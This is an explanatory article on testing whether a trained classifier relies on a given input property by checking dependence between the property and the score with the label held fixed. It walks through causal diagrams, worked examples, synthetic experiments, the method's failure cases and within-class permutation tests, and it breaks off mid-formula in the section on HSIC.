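# Testing whether a trained classifier relies on a given property of its input

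## What it means for a classifier to rely on a property

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes. It might sort photographs into "dog" and "cat", or pictures of skin lesions into "melanoma" and "benign mole". Most classifiers learn from examples, which are inputs paired with their correct classes, called labels. A training procedure adjusts the program's numerical weights until its outputs match the labels as well as possible. Given a new input, the trained classifier computes a score for each class, and a threshold turns the scores into a decision. Below, Y is the label and P is the score before any threshold is applied.

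Training pushes the scores towards the labels but leaves open which aspects of the input the scores depend on. *Understanding Deep Learning* (Reimers, 2023), a doctoral thesis from the University of Jena, describes how engineers built older programs for classifying skin lesions. They separated the lesion from the background, computed medically relevant measurements, kept the most predictive ones and trained a simple classifier on those alone, which left little doubt about what the scores depended on. A deep neural network, which consists of many layers of simple computing units, starts from the raw pixels and learns both the measurements and the classification in a single optimisation. The results are more accurate, but no person chose the measurements, and they are hard to recover from the weights.

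A classifier's accuracy does not reveal which properties it relies on. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes two networks that reach high accuracy on the same task involving glasses while relying on different aspects of the images. Some of these aspects were shortcuts, meaning properties that predict the label in the available data but are not what the task is about. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains how training can produce this result. Once the network uses a shortcut to classify most of the training examples confidently, its error on those examples levels off, and training does little more to make it use the intended properties. The network then overfits to the minority of examples that the shortcut gets wrong. It can do well on data like its training data but fail badly after a small change in circumstances.

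Still, a trained classifier may rely on only some of the attributes that correlate with the label, a distinction *UNMASK* (2026) draws for text classifiers. Inspecting the data alone therefore cannot show whether a classifier relies on a given property.

A property, X, is anything that one can measure or record for each input. Many papers call it a feature, but some, such as *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), use "property". Some properties, such as the symmetry of a lesion, the position of an object or the average brightness of a photograph, are functions of the whole input rather than parts of the picture. A patient's age comes from medical records, and the classifier may never receive it as a number. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues point out in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* (2021)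 that an image contains clues to age, such as body hair, so the classifier can still rely on it.

Getting a value of X for every input can take some work. Reimers discusses a classifier that separates American crows from fish crows, which look very similar, and that might use water in the background as a sign of the fish crow. A formula could measure how closely the lower half of each photograph resembles a plain blue picture. Annotators could instead record whether each photograph shows water, or they could label only a tenth of the photographs and train a small auxiliary classifier to label the rest. The formula stays closest to what the classifier receives, but few meaningful properties can be computed with a formula. Annotation is slow, and an expert may draw on knowledge that the image does not contain. The auxiliary classifier adds its own errors.

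A classifier relies on a property if the property enters the computation of the score, so that a change in the property alone would change the score for some inputs. Making that change while holding the rest of the input fixed, and then reading the new score, is an intervention. In symbols, let W be the weights, X̄ the rest of the input and F the function that the classifier computes. The question is which of two descriptions holds:

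$$P = F(W, X, \bar{X}) \quad \text{or} \quad P = F(W, \bar{X}).$$

A classifier as a whole either relies on a property or does not, and a slight influence counts as much as a strong one. If two properties determine each other exactly, as a length and its cube do, the definition does not distinguish relying on one from relying on the other, because any function of one is also a function of the other.

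### Why correlation misleads

Reimers, Runge and Denzler, in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, give two reasons why the correlation between X and P across many inputs is a poor guide to whether a classifier relies on a property. First, correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, but neural networks compute curved functions, and a curved relation can have a correlation of zero. For example, if a number is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, it has no correlation with its square, although it determines the square completely. The second reason is confounding, in which a third quantity, the confounder, makes two others vary together although neither affects the other.

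An example from Reimers's thesis shows confounding in its simplest form. Each input consists of two numbers, and each number is the label, 0 or 1, plus random noise of variance 0.1:

$$x_1 = Y + e_1, \qquad x_2 = Y + e_2.$$

The two noise terms are independent. Either number alone is enough to classify most inputs correctly. The classifier uses only the first number, x₁, and its score is 1/(1 + exp(−(x₁ − ½))), which increases with x₁. By construction, it relies on x₁ and not on x₂.

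Now suppose the two classes are equally common. The label has variance 0.25, and since it is the only thing the two numbers share, their covariance is 0.25 as well. Each number has a total variance of 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. The correlation between them is

$$\frac{0.25}{0.35} \approx 0.71.$$

The score is nearly a straight-line function of x₁ over the relevant range, so it correlates with the unused x₂ about as strongly as x₁ does. Anyone who judged reliance by correlation would conclude that the classifier uses both numbers. Among inputs with label 1, however, x₁ is 1 plus one noise term and x₂ is 1 plus the other, and the correlation between them is exactly zero. The score still varies with x₁ in that group, but no longer with x₂.

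Real measurements can behave the same way. Reimers takes twenty American football players, ten linemen and ten wide receivers, and builds one classifier that uses only body weight and another that uses only 40-yard dash time. In the figures he lists, weight and time correlate at 0.94 across the twenty players, because linemen are heavier and slower. The correlation is −0.11 among the linemen alone and 0.06 among the receivers alone.

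Holding the label fixed helps in these cases because the two measurements are correlated only through the label. If heavier receivers were also slower, running time would be correlated with the weight-only classifier's score even among receivers, and we would wrongly conclude from a comparison within the class that the classifier relies on running time.

### Independence and how to test it

Two quantities are independent if knowing the value of one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. Independence is stronger than zero correlation because it also rules out nonlinear relations. Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if they are independent among cases that share the same value of the third. Otherwise, they are conditionally dependent.

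*Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner* (2021) notes that, in general, neither kind of independence implies the other. The unused number x₂ and the score are dependent overall but independent given the label. Two fair coin tosses are an example of the reverse. They are independent overall, but once we know whether they match, either result determines the other.

The label-conditioned test applies this idea to a classifier by testing whether X and P are independent given Y (written X ⊥ P | Y). The rest-conditioned test holds fixed the remaining parts of the input instead of the label. In the two-number example, it would compare inputs with the same x₁ and different x₂. These all receive the same score, so by this test, too, the classifier does not rely on x₂. But with an image of a hundred thousand pixels, no two inputs agree on all the rest, so the comparison needs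 a model of what the part being tested could have looked like.

Some dependence always appears by chance in finite data, and a statistical test is a rule for deciding when chance is an implausible explanation. The test starts from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that the analyst keeps unless there is strong evidence against it, which here is that X and P are independent. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. One way to estimate it is to compute the correlation between X and P, randomly reassign the values of X to the inputs, recompute the correlation, and repeat the shuffling many times. Shuffling removes any real connection between X and P, so the share of shuffled correlations at least as large as the original one estimates the p-value. When Reimers did this for the two-number example without regard to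 the label, the p-value was below one in a thousand for both the used and the unused number. The test correctly detected dependence in both cases, but dependence does not establish that the classifier relies on the number.

The analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a significance level chosen beforehand. This level is often 0.05, a convention that goes back to a subjective choice by the statistician R. A. Fisher. At that level, about one in twenty tests of independent quantities gives a false alarm. Negative controls help to detect methods with a higher false alarm rate. These are properties that the classifier should have no reason to use, such as an image's file number, and frequent alarms on them cast doubt on the method's other findings. A p-value does not measure the strength of a dependence, because a tiny dependence in a huge dataset can give a smaller p-value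 than a large dependence in a small one.

The opposite error is to miss a dependence that exists. A test's power is its chance of detecting such a dependence, and it grows with the number of cases and the strength of the dependence. With only ten football players, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 in either direction to be significant at the 0.05 level, so the linemen's −0.11 is compatible with either no connection between weight and speed or a moderate one. Finding no dependence is weak evidence that a classifier doesn't rely on a property unless the test had high power.

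### Where purpose-built data and heatmaps stop

The most direct way to check whether a classifier relies on a property is to build data in which only that property varies. This is easy for some properties. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The test set has the same patch pasted into every photograph of a ship, and all other images are unchanged. Accuracy on the patched ships then indicates whether a network has come to associate the patch with dogs.

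A lesion's symmetry cannot be changed on its own. Reimers and colleagues observe that making a symmetric lesion asymmetric requires replacing a large part of the image, which also changes the lesion's area, its mean colour, and the length and shape of its border. There are infinitely many ways to make this edit, and they change these other properties by different amounts, so the result of the test depends on which one is chosen. Age is also difficult to isolate, because no one can photograph the same lesion on the same patient at a different age. Image generators can attempt such edits, but medical image collections are often too small to train a good one.

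A gentler method is to select from existing data until the property is equally common in every class. This works only if the data contains every combination of class and property. In one large public archive of skin images, the coloured patches beside some lesions come from a single study of benign moles, so no selection from those images can produce a melanoma with a patch. If some combinations are rare, balancing means discarding much of the other data. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that balancing often shrinks a training set and lowers performance, and that medical data may have several sensitive attributes at once. Test data is also hard to balance across several properties, since two classes and five yes-or-no properties make 64 combinations to fill. Rebalancing also requires someone to know in advance which correlation to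 break, which *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* considers impractical for realistic problems with many correlations.

The more common check, a heatmap or saliency map, needs no new data. It is a picture that marks the parts of one input that matter most for the output, according to some method. Some methods calculate how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Others cover one region at a time and record how much the score changes, and a third group combines each pixel's value with the score's rate of change at that pixel. Researchers have disputed how faithfully these maps reflect the classifier, but even a perfectly faithful map is limited by its format.

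A heatmap describes a single input, whereas reliance concerns the classifier as a whole. Averaging many heatmaps does not easily reveal what the classifier relies on overall, because a beak or a wheel appears in a different place in each photograph. A heatmap can also mark only places. If a score rises when the object is near the top of the picture, the heatmap will mark the object, just as it would if position made no difference. Symmetry is a relation between the halves of a shape, so it has no location of its own to mark. Of the twelve properties that Reimers and colleagues examined in skin cancer classifiers, only the coloured patches correspond to a region of the image.

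Even when a property has a location in the input, highlighting that location is ambiguous. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes this as a problem of "where" versus "what", since the map shows the location but leaves people to guess what the model detects there. Reimers illustrates this with two North American sparrows, one of which has a yellow spot between eye and bill. A heatmap for a simple colour-based classifier highlights the spot, but the highlight would look the same whether the score depended on the spot's size, its colour or both. The other species is distinguished by lacking the spot, so there is nothing to highlight.

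When a saliency map can't show a property, people tend to explain the classifier's behaviour by what the map does show. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw heatmaps more often mentioned legs, tails and outlines when they described what the classifier used, while those without heatmaps more often mentioned colour and background. Colour and contrast may well affect the score, but they are properties of the image in general rather than of particular pixels. According to the study, heatmaps might lead people to give such properties too little weight.

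The label-conditioned test needs only three values for each input: the property, the label and the score. It requires no altered images or access to the weights, and it applies to symmetry or age in the same way as to any other numerical property. Someone has to name the property first, and a heatmap can help with this. If a heatmap highlights the sparrow's yellow spot, an analyst can measure the spot's area and colour and test each separately. Inferring reliance from dependence within a class requires a separate justification, which Reimers and colleagues derive from a structural causal model, a diagram showing which quantities determine which others, with functions specifying how.

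## Synthetic inputs with a known answer, and the derivation of the test

A structural causal model has one function for each variable, which computes it from some of the other variables and from random noise that no other function uses. In the model's diagram, an arrow runs from A to B if the function for B takes A as an input, and no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Observations alone aren't enough to determine the arrows. Reimers describes two systems that produce identical data. In the first, A is drawn at random and B is a rescaled sum of A and noise, and in the second, the roles of A and B are swapped. Changing A by hand would change B only in the first system.

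Trained classifiers suit this kind of model better than most natural systems do. People wrote the training procedure and the program that computes the score, so we already know most of the arrows.

### The causal diagram of supervised learning

Reimers, Runge and Denzler, in *Using Causal Inference to Globally Understand Black Box Predictors Beyond Saliency Maps*, reduced supervised learning to six variables in 2019:

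- Y, the label of the input
- TS, the training set of labelled examples
- W, the weights that training produces
- X, the property under investigation
- X̄, the other properties of the input
- P, the score

Arrows from Y to TS, X and X̄ represent sampling. To get a picture for the class "dog", as Reimers explains it, someone finds a dog and photographs it under whatever conditions happen to hold. The label comes first, and the properties of the picture follow from the label and from chance. An arrow from TS to W represents training, and arrows from W and X̄ to P represent the computation of the score. Leaving out the noise, the model is

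$$TS = S_T(Y), \qquad W = T(TS), \qquad (X, \bar{X}) = S_F(Y),$$

where S_T samples the training set, S_F samples a single new input and T is the training procedure. The score is either F(W, X, X̄) or F(W, X̄). The only arrow in doubt is the one from X to P.

### Why the label has to stay fixed

In 2020, Reimers and colleagues based the test on a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If two quantities are dependent, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. In the second case, the dependence disappears among cases that share the same value of the common cause, which Reichenbach called screening off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) describes his example of a theatre troupe whose two leading actors eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted on one night in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability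 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on all others. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, but independent illnesses at the same overall rate would coincide on only 2.9%. On nights with tainted food, both are ill with probability 0.64, which equals 0.8 × 0.8, so their illnesses are independent on those nights.

In a classifier, the label plays the part of the food. Suppose that X and P are dependent. P cannot cause X, because the program computes the score only after the input exists. The only common cause in the diagram is Y, which connects X and P along two routes:

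$$X \leftarrow Y \rightarrow TS \rightarrow W \rightarrow P \qquad \text{and} \qquad X \leftarrow Y \rightarrow \bar{X} \rightarrow P.$$

Holding Y fixed blocks both. If X and P still vary together, there must be an arrow from X to P, which means the classifier relies on X.

A single trained classifier produces every score with the same weights, so the route through the weights carries no variation. Only the route through X̄ remains, and for that route a short proof can replace Reichenbach's principle. Consider only inputs with the same label, and suppose that the classifier does not rely on X. The score P is then F(W, X̄) with W constant, so it is a function of X̄ alone. If X̄ is independent of X among these inputs, then any function of X̄ is too, including P. In that case, any dependence between X and P within the class shows that the classifier relies on X.

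The proof requires X̄ to be independent of X within each class, and only the 2019 paper defines X̄ that way, as the set of all properties independent of X given the label. The 2020 paper defines it as the set of properties independent of X, without conditioning on the label. This definition excludes properties that the proof has to include. In the earlier example with two noisy copies of the label, x₁ and x₂ correlate at 0.71 across all inputs, so X̄ could not include x₁ when we test x₂, even though the score depends on x₁ alone. Independence across all inputs also doesn't guarantee independence within a class. The diagram in the 2020 paper has arrows from the label to both X and X̄, which makes sense only with the 2019 definition.

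The independence must also hold for X̄ as a whole, not just for each of its components. For example, whether two fair coin tosses match is independent of each toss, but the two tosses together determine it.

The better definition still depends on the underlying assumption. Suppose a classifier uses a property Z that varies with X within the class, as often happens in photographs. Because Z is not X or part of X̄, neither F(W, X, X̄) nor F(W, X̄) describes the classifier.

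### The assumptions behind the diagram

The proof shows only that dependence implies reliance. To conclude from independence that a classifier ignores a property, we need a further assumption. The 2019 paper covers both directions with two general conditions that link a causal diagram to probabilities.

To state them, we need a rule for when a path between two variables is blocked. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path that runs through it, unless the variable is a collider, meaning that two arrows of the path point into it. A collider blocks the path by itself, and holding it fixed opens the path. In the coin example, both tosses have arrows into "the coins match", so they become dependent only once we know whether the coins match.

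Under the Markov condition, two variables are independent whenever every path between them is blocked. The faithfulness condition is the converse, that they are independent only when every path is blocked. In the diagram of supervised learning, Y blocks every path from X to P except the direct arrow. If both conditions hold, X and P are independent given Y exactly when the direct arrow is missing.

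The Markov condition provably holds whenever the noise terms in the model are independent of one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), it typically fails if someone records a common cause too coarsely, for instance as "high" or "low" when the exact value matters. Class labels are often this coarse. If the label is "bird" and the species determines both size and colour, size and colour will still vary together among birds. The condition can also fail when two variables overlap. The sums A + B and B + C are dependent because both contain B, although neither sum affects the other.

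Faithfulness fails when two effects cancel exactly. In linear models this requires a perfect balance of coefficients. Such cases make up a vanishing share of all possible ones, but they can occur, and the encyclopedia treats faithfulness as a methodological principle. Under this principle, one should prefer a causal structure that implies an observed independence to one that is merely consistent with it.

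Reimers, Runge and Denzler add two assumptions about the data, that the label generates the input and that no other confounding occurs in the process. They acknowledge that the Markov and faithfulness conditions are hard to check and that this makes it difficult to know whether the method suits a given classifier.

The thesis examines which parts of the diagram are essential. If the classifier uses only property X, the route through X̄ disappears, and the conclusion stays the same. If training involves no randomness, the weights contain nothing that is not already in the training set, so one can drop W from the diagram, and Y still blocks all the indirect routes. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores its training examples and compares new inputs with them.

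Reimers also argues that the diagram omits no hidden confounder. This is convincing for the weights and the score, because known algorithms compute both from known inputs. He then extends the claim to the properties of a single image, using the colour values of the top left pixel as an example. Changing the red value does not automatically change the green value, so neither causes the other. The sum of the colour values does change with the red value, so he excludes it from X̄. But the red and green values can still have a common cause. Among photographs of dogs, stronger light raises both values, and the label "dog" does not determine the light. The 2019 paper more cautiously lists the absence of further confounding as an assumption.

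Other causal models of classifiers make weaker assumptions. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) also relies on the Markov and faithfulness conditions but allows for hidden common causes. It treats a property as unconnected to the prediction if the two are independent given some subset of the measured variables. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* models the input as a possibly infinite collection of properties, which may cause one another or correlate for other reasons. The label is one of these properties.

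### Recovering the spread of an 8 × 8 field

With most neural networks, nobody knows which properties they rely on, so no one can mark a test's verdict as right or wrong. The 2019 paper therefore uses artificial data and includes estimators whose workings are known. Each input is a field of 64 numbers,

$$a_{ij} = \alpha\,\varepsilon_{ij} + \beta,$$

where the ε values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The thesis specifies that α and β are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The task is to recover α, the spread of the values, so the true α serves as the label. The test examines two properties of each field, its mean and its standard deviation. In normally distributed data these two are independent once α is fixed, which satisfies the main requirement of the proof by construction.

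The experiment compares four estimators. One computes the standard deviation. Another is a neural network with four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at many positions. A linear estimator takes a weighted sum of the 64 values, and an "oracle" reports the true α without using the field. The network and the linear estimator were trained on 20,000 fields, and all four were evaluated on 10,000 others. Reimers, Runge and Denzler tested for independence at a significance level of 0.01, using a test that Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt introduced in *Fast Conditional Independence Test for Vector Variables with Large Sample Sizes* (2018).

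| Estimator | Mean squared error | p-value for the mean | p-value for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.0026 | 0.5137 | 0.0014 |
| Neural network | 0.0153 | 0.4576 | 0.0091 |
| Linear | 0.0840 | 0.0052 | 0.3710 |
| Oracle | 0 | 0.0591 | 0.0728 |

The test flags the standard deviation for both the estimator that computes it and the neural network. For the linear estimator, it flags only the mean. These results are as expected, though the network's p-value of 0.0091 is only just below the threshold.

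An error of 0.0026 is about what chance produces when one estimates a spread from 64 values. Always guessing ½ would give an error of 1/12, or about 0.083, so the linear estimator learned nothing useful about α. Its output still varies slightly with the mean, probably because of accidental patterns in the training set. Reimers, Runge and Denzler consider this result useful in practice because it lets users anticipate that the estimator will do even worse on fields with a very different mean.

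The known answer for the linear estimator is only approximate. According to the thesis, a weighted sum cannot depend on the standard deviation, but this is strictly true only if all 64 weights are equal. With unequal weights, stretching the values away from their mean changes the sum slightly.

The estimator that computes the standard deviation outputs the property itself, so its dependence on the property is as strong as possible. Yet its p-value is 0.0014, not far below the linear estimator's 0.0052, which again shows that p-values do not measure the strength of a dependence.

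The oracle uses neither property, and the test correctly flags neither. If α were not held fixed, the standard deviation would appear highly relevant, because it closely follows the oracle's output. Reimers, Runge and Denzler take this as evidence for conditioning on the true value. However, both p-values are fairly low for an output that does not vary at all once α is fixed. At a significance level of 0.1, the test would have wrongly flagged both properties. The p-values may be low because α is continuous, so a test can hold it only approximately fixed.

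For comparison, the paper shows the three common kinds of heatmap for each estimator. Reimers, Runge and Denzler could not tell from any of them whether an estimator used the mean or the standard deviation. They could identify only the oracle, whose heatmaps were zero everywhere.

### Telling a box from a cross

The 2020 paper adds an image experiment in which the answer can be read from the classifier's weights. Each image shows either a box or a cross. Dark pixels have the value 0 and light pixels 0.9, and every pixel receives independent noise between 0 and 0.1. Seven patterns, each three pixels by two, appear in every box and no cross, so any one of them is enough to separate the classes.

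The classifier is a tiny neural network with a single 3 × 2 filter. It compares the filter with every part of the image and keeps the highest match. Because it has only one filter, it can learn only one pattern, and the six filter weights show which. After training on 10,000 images, it classified every test image correctly, with positive outputs for boxes and negative outputs for crosses.

For each pattern, the property X is the highest match between that pattern and any part of the image. Reimers and colleagues first computed r², the squared correlation between each property and the score. It was 1.000 for the pattern in the filter and between 0.978 and 0.985 for the other six. All seven correlations are high because all seven patterns are present in boxes and absent from crosses. In the label-conditioned test, only the pattern in the filter was significant at the 0.05 level, with a p-value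 of 0.000. The p-values for the other six ranged from 0.384 to 0.980.

The pixel noise makes this possible because it makes each box slightly different, so the match with each pattern and the score both vary within the class. The score varies with the noise in the pixels that the filter matches, and the other pixels have separate noise. If two patterns covered some of the same pixels, they would share part of this noise and could be dependent within the class, as the sums A + B and B + C can be because both include B. In the thesis, Reimers repeats the experiment with the three striped patterns but not the four corners.

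Both experiments are favourable cases because the data at least approximately meets the requirements of the proof, and the property the classifier uses is often almost a copy of the score. The results support the derivation, but they give little idea of how often the test would miss a weaker influence in a real classifier.

### When the properties determine the label

The derivation assumes that the label generates the input. In some tasks, someone instead assigns the label based on the input's properties. For example, a clinic might refer every patient whose lesion is asymmetric or large. Holding the label fixed can then create a dependence between properties that were otherwise independent.

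Let X and Z be independent fair coins, each 0 or 1. The label Y is "X or Z", so it is 1 unless both coins are 0. The classifier outputs Z and never reads X, which makes it correct three times out of four. Among inputs with Y = 1, three combinations of (X, Z) are equally likely: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Therefore

$$\Pr(Z = 1 \mid X = 1, Y = 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \Pr(Z = 1 \mid X = 0, Y = 1) = 1.$$

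If X is 0, only Z can have made the label 1. Among inputs with label 1, X and the score have a correlation of −0.5, and with enough data the label-conditioned test will wrongly report that the classifier relies on X. In the diagram, Y is a collider between X and Z, and holding it fixed opens the path between them. A test that ignored the label would give the right answer here, since X and Z are independent overall, but it gave the wrong answer for the two noisy copies of the label, so neither test is right for every task.

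Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, prove which kind of independence to expect under different causal structures. They consider a predictor whose output would stay the same if a given property had been different. This requires slightly more than ignoring the property itself, because changing the property may also change other parts of the input.

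If the label causes the input, the output of such a predictor must be independent of the property given the label. The paper's example is predicting a film's star rating from the text of a review, where the reviewer's opinion shapes the text. If the input causes the label, the output must be independent of the property without conditioning on the label. An example is predicting how many readers will mark a product review as helpful, since they vote after reading it. In this second case, the property and the label may have a common cause, but they must not affect which cases enter the dataset. If they do, and their association results purely from that selection, the output must instead be independent of the property given the label.

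Veitch and colleagues warn that the two kinds of independence are generally incompatible. An analyst therefore has to know how the labels came about before choosing a test, and cannot always work this out from the three values recorded for each input.

### When the score equals the label

The test also fails if the score is constant within each class, as when a classifier outputs exactly 1 for every input with label 1 and exactly 0 for every input with label 0. A constant is independent of everything, so the test will find no dependence on any property, including those the classifier relies on.

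The oracle in the 8 × 8 experiment is such a case. It ignored the field, so the negative verdict was correct. But an estimator that calculated α perfectly from the field would have produced the same outputs. The test receives only the property, the label and the score, so it could not distinguish the two.

The test can still detect dependence in a perfectly accurate classifier if the output varies within each class. Suppose each input contains a single number, which lies between 0 and 0.4 in one class and between 0.6 and 1 in the other. A classifier that outputs 1 above 0.5 and 0 below it makes no mistakes, but its output is constant within each class, so the test misses the dependence. If the classifier instead outputs a score that rises smoothly with the number, a threshold at the midpoint still classifies every input correctly, but the score varies within each class and the test can detect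 the dependence. The box-and-cross network was of this second kind. Applying a threshold would remove the variation within each class, which is one reason to test the score first. A network whose scores all lie very close to 0 or 1 is near the problematic case because its scores vary only slightly within each class.

A theorem in Reimers's thesis depends on the same fact. It concerns adversarial debiasing, a group of training methods that penalise a network for using an unwanted property B. In the linear version of his model, the label is a multiple of some true signal S, and B is partly determined by S:

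$$Y = \zeta S, \qquad B = \alpha_1 S + \alpha_2 B^{*},$$

where B* is independent of S. The best possible classifier recovers S from the image and outputs Y. Its covariance with B is ζα₁ times the variance of S, which is not zero unless the data is unbiased or the signal is useless. Once the label is fixed, the covariance is exactly zero.

Reimers concludes that a penalty on overall dependence would push training away from the best classifier, while a penalty on dependence given the label would not. This is a good argument for the second penalty, but it doesn't show that a classifier with zero dependence given the label ignores B. The covariance is zero because the best classifier's output is the label, and it would be zero for any other classifier that always outputs the correct label, whatever properties it uses.

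### When effects cancel

A classifier can rely on a property even if, within each class, its score varies and is independent of that property. Suppose that, within a class, X and Z are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Let the score be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Changing X alone always changes the score. Yet the score is 1 half the time whether X is 0 or 1, so X and the score are independent. The same holds for Z. Both the 2019 paper and the thesis mention the exclusive-or as a violation of faithfulness.

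Fawkes and Evans (2023) show in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that independence relations alone do not limit how often changing a cause would change the outcome. In their example, a yes-or-no outcome has probability ½ whether a yes-or-no cause is present or absent. The data is compatible with a cause that never makes a difference, a cause that reverses the outcome every time, and everything in between.

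Fawkes and Evans also prove that, among models whose variables take finitely many values and satisfy the required independence relations, those in which the cause truly makes no difference have measure zero, like a single point on a line. Defenders of faithfulness use a similar argument for the opposite conclusion, since exact cancellations also have measure zero among all possible models. Neither result shows what training does in practice. A network that never received a property will ignore it, however rare such functions are in a space of models. Still, Fawkes and Evans have a strong case against treating a negative test as proof that the property makes no difference.

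Testing several properties together can detect a dependence that separate tests miss. In the exclusive-or example, the pair (X, Z) determines the score completely, so a sufficiently flexible test of the pair would detect the dependence. But the analyst would have to suspect in advance that the combination matters.

### Properties that carry the same information

By the definition of reliance, a classifier that relies on a length also relies on its cube. The test cannot separate the two either, because if one is independent of the score given the label, so is the other. The same is true of any two properties related by an invertible function, such as a number and its exponential. The p-values may still differ in a finite sample, because some tests detect certain shapes of dependence more easily than others, but this difference does not indicate which property the classifier uses.

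The test also counts a property as relevant if it contains what the classifier uses plus other information. If the score depends on a number x, it also depends on the pair (x, y). Reimers and colleagues consider this desirable, since the pair contains what the classifier uses. To find redundant properties among those flagged, they suggest measuring how much information the properties share.

The test's result is less predictable for a function that discards information. Suppose x is equally likely to be positive or negative at every size, and the score depends only on its sign. The test would flag x but not its absolute value, which gives no information about the sign.

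Properties that are different but related pose the harder problem. Reimers's example is the height and volume of objects. Either can vary while the other stays fixed, but in almost any dataset taller objects tend to have more volume, so a test of height will come out positive for a classifier that uses only volume. Reimers offers several replies in the thesis.

The result is a false alarm under the definition of reliance used here, which holds the rest of the input fixed. It may still be what the user wants if the question is what would happen to taller objects, because simply making an object taller also increases its volume, which changes the score.

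Reimers also suggests testing a corrected property, the part of the height h that the volume v does not predict:

$$X_{h \setminus v} = h - \mathrm{E}(h \mid v).$$

E(h | v) is the average height of objects with volume v. He notes that this works only if height and volume are related in every class and in the same way throughout the data. Even then, subtracting the average may not make the result independent of volume. If large objects vary more in height than small ones, the size of the remaining differences still depends on volume. The analyst must also already suspect volume and have measured it.

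His remaining replies are weaker. He expects few false alarms with images and other high-dimensional inputs, because these contain many independent properties. But their number doesn't matter if the property being tested varies with something the classifier uses. He also proposes that a person could work out what a group of flagged properties have in common, much as people interpret a set of example images.

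Reimers does not recommend the method for exploring a classifier without prior ideas or for ranking properties by importance, because each test is separate. He intends it for fields such as medicine and climate science, where experts can name a few plausible properties beforehand, and for bias checks, where the property is already known.

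## Measuring dependence within a class from a finite sample

A label-conditioned test needs a statistic that grows with the dependence between X and P within the classes, and a way to tell how large that statistic would get by chance. Published tests differ in both, but if the label is categorical, a simple shuffling scheme works with any statistic.

### Shuffling within each class

Suppose a test set contains six inputs, three from each class.

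| Label Y | Property X | Score P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 |

Across all six, the score rises almost steadily with the property. The six scores can be ordered in 720 ways, and only 10 of these give a correlation at least as strong in either direction, so a test that ignored the label would have a p-value of 10/720, or about 0.014.

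To hold the label fixed, we subtract the class average from each value of the property, which gives −1, 0 and 1 in both classes. We multiply each of these deviations by the score and add up the products. Class 0 contributes 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 and class 1 contributes 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so the statistic is 0.3. Then we shuffle the scores within each class. The three scores in each class can be ordered in six ways, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. A single class contributes 0.2 in one of its orders, 0.1 in two, −0.1 in two and −0.2 in one. The total is therefore at least 0.3 in 5 of the 36 combinations and at most −0.3 in another 5. The p-value is 10/36, or about 0.28, so there is no longer clear evidence of a connection between the property and the score.

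Six inputs are too few for any firm conclusion, because even a perfect ordering in both classes would give a p-value of 2/36, or 0.056. Larger test sets have too many orders to list, so analysts usually draw about a thousand at random and count the original order as one more.

This procedure has an exact false alarm rate. If X and P are independent within each class, and the inputs are separate draws, then every order of the scores within a class is equally likely. The statistic for the original order therefore falls in the top 1% at most 1% of the time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves this for any statistic and any distribution, so a badly chosen statistic reduces the test's power without causing extra false alarms.

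The test has no power if every value of the conditioning variable occurs only once, because shuffling within groups then changes nothing. This would happen with a face recognition system that has one test photograph per person. The guarantee fails if the inputs are not independent draws, for instance if the test set contains several photographs of the same lesion.

### What each test measures

**Partial correlation** is the simplest statistic. It subtracts the class averages from both quantities,

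$$X_{|Y} = X - \mathrm{E}(X \mid Y), \qquad P_{|Y} = P - \mathrm{E}(P \mid Y),$$

and squares the correlation between the two remainders, or residuals. The result is the share of the score's variance within the classes that a linear function of the property explains. It misses curved relations. It also misses a property that makes the classifier more confident in both directions. Sharper photographs, for example, might raise the score in class 1 and lower it in class 0, and the two trends would cancel. Reimers and colleagues consider this an advantage in their work on skin lesions, because they want to know whether a property speaks for or against a diagnosis. By the definition of reliance, though, the test would miss a real case.

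**HSIC**, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, can detect curved relations because it compares pairs of inputs. A kernel converts the distance between two values into a similarity. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(a, b) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for equal values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For m inputs, let K be the m × m table of similarities between their property values and L the same table for their scores. Then

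$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(m-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H_{ij} = \mathbb{1}_{i=j} - \frac{1}{m}.$$

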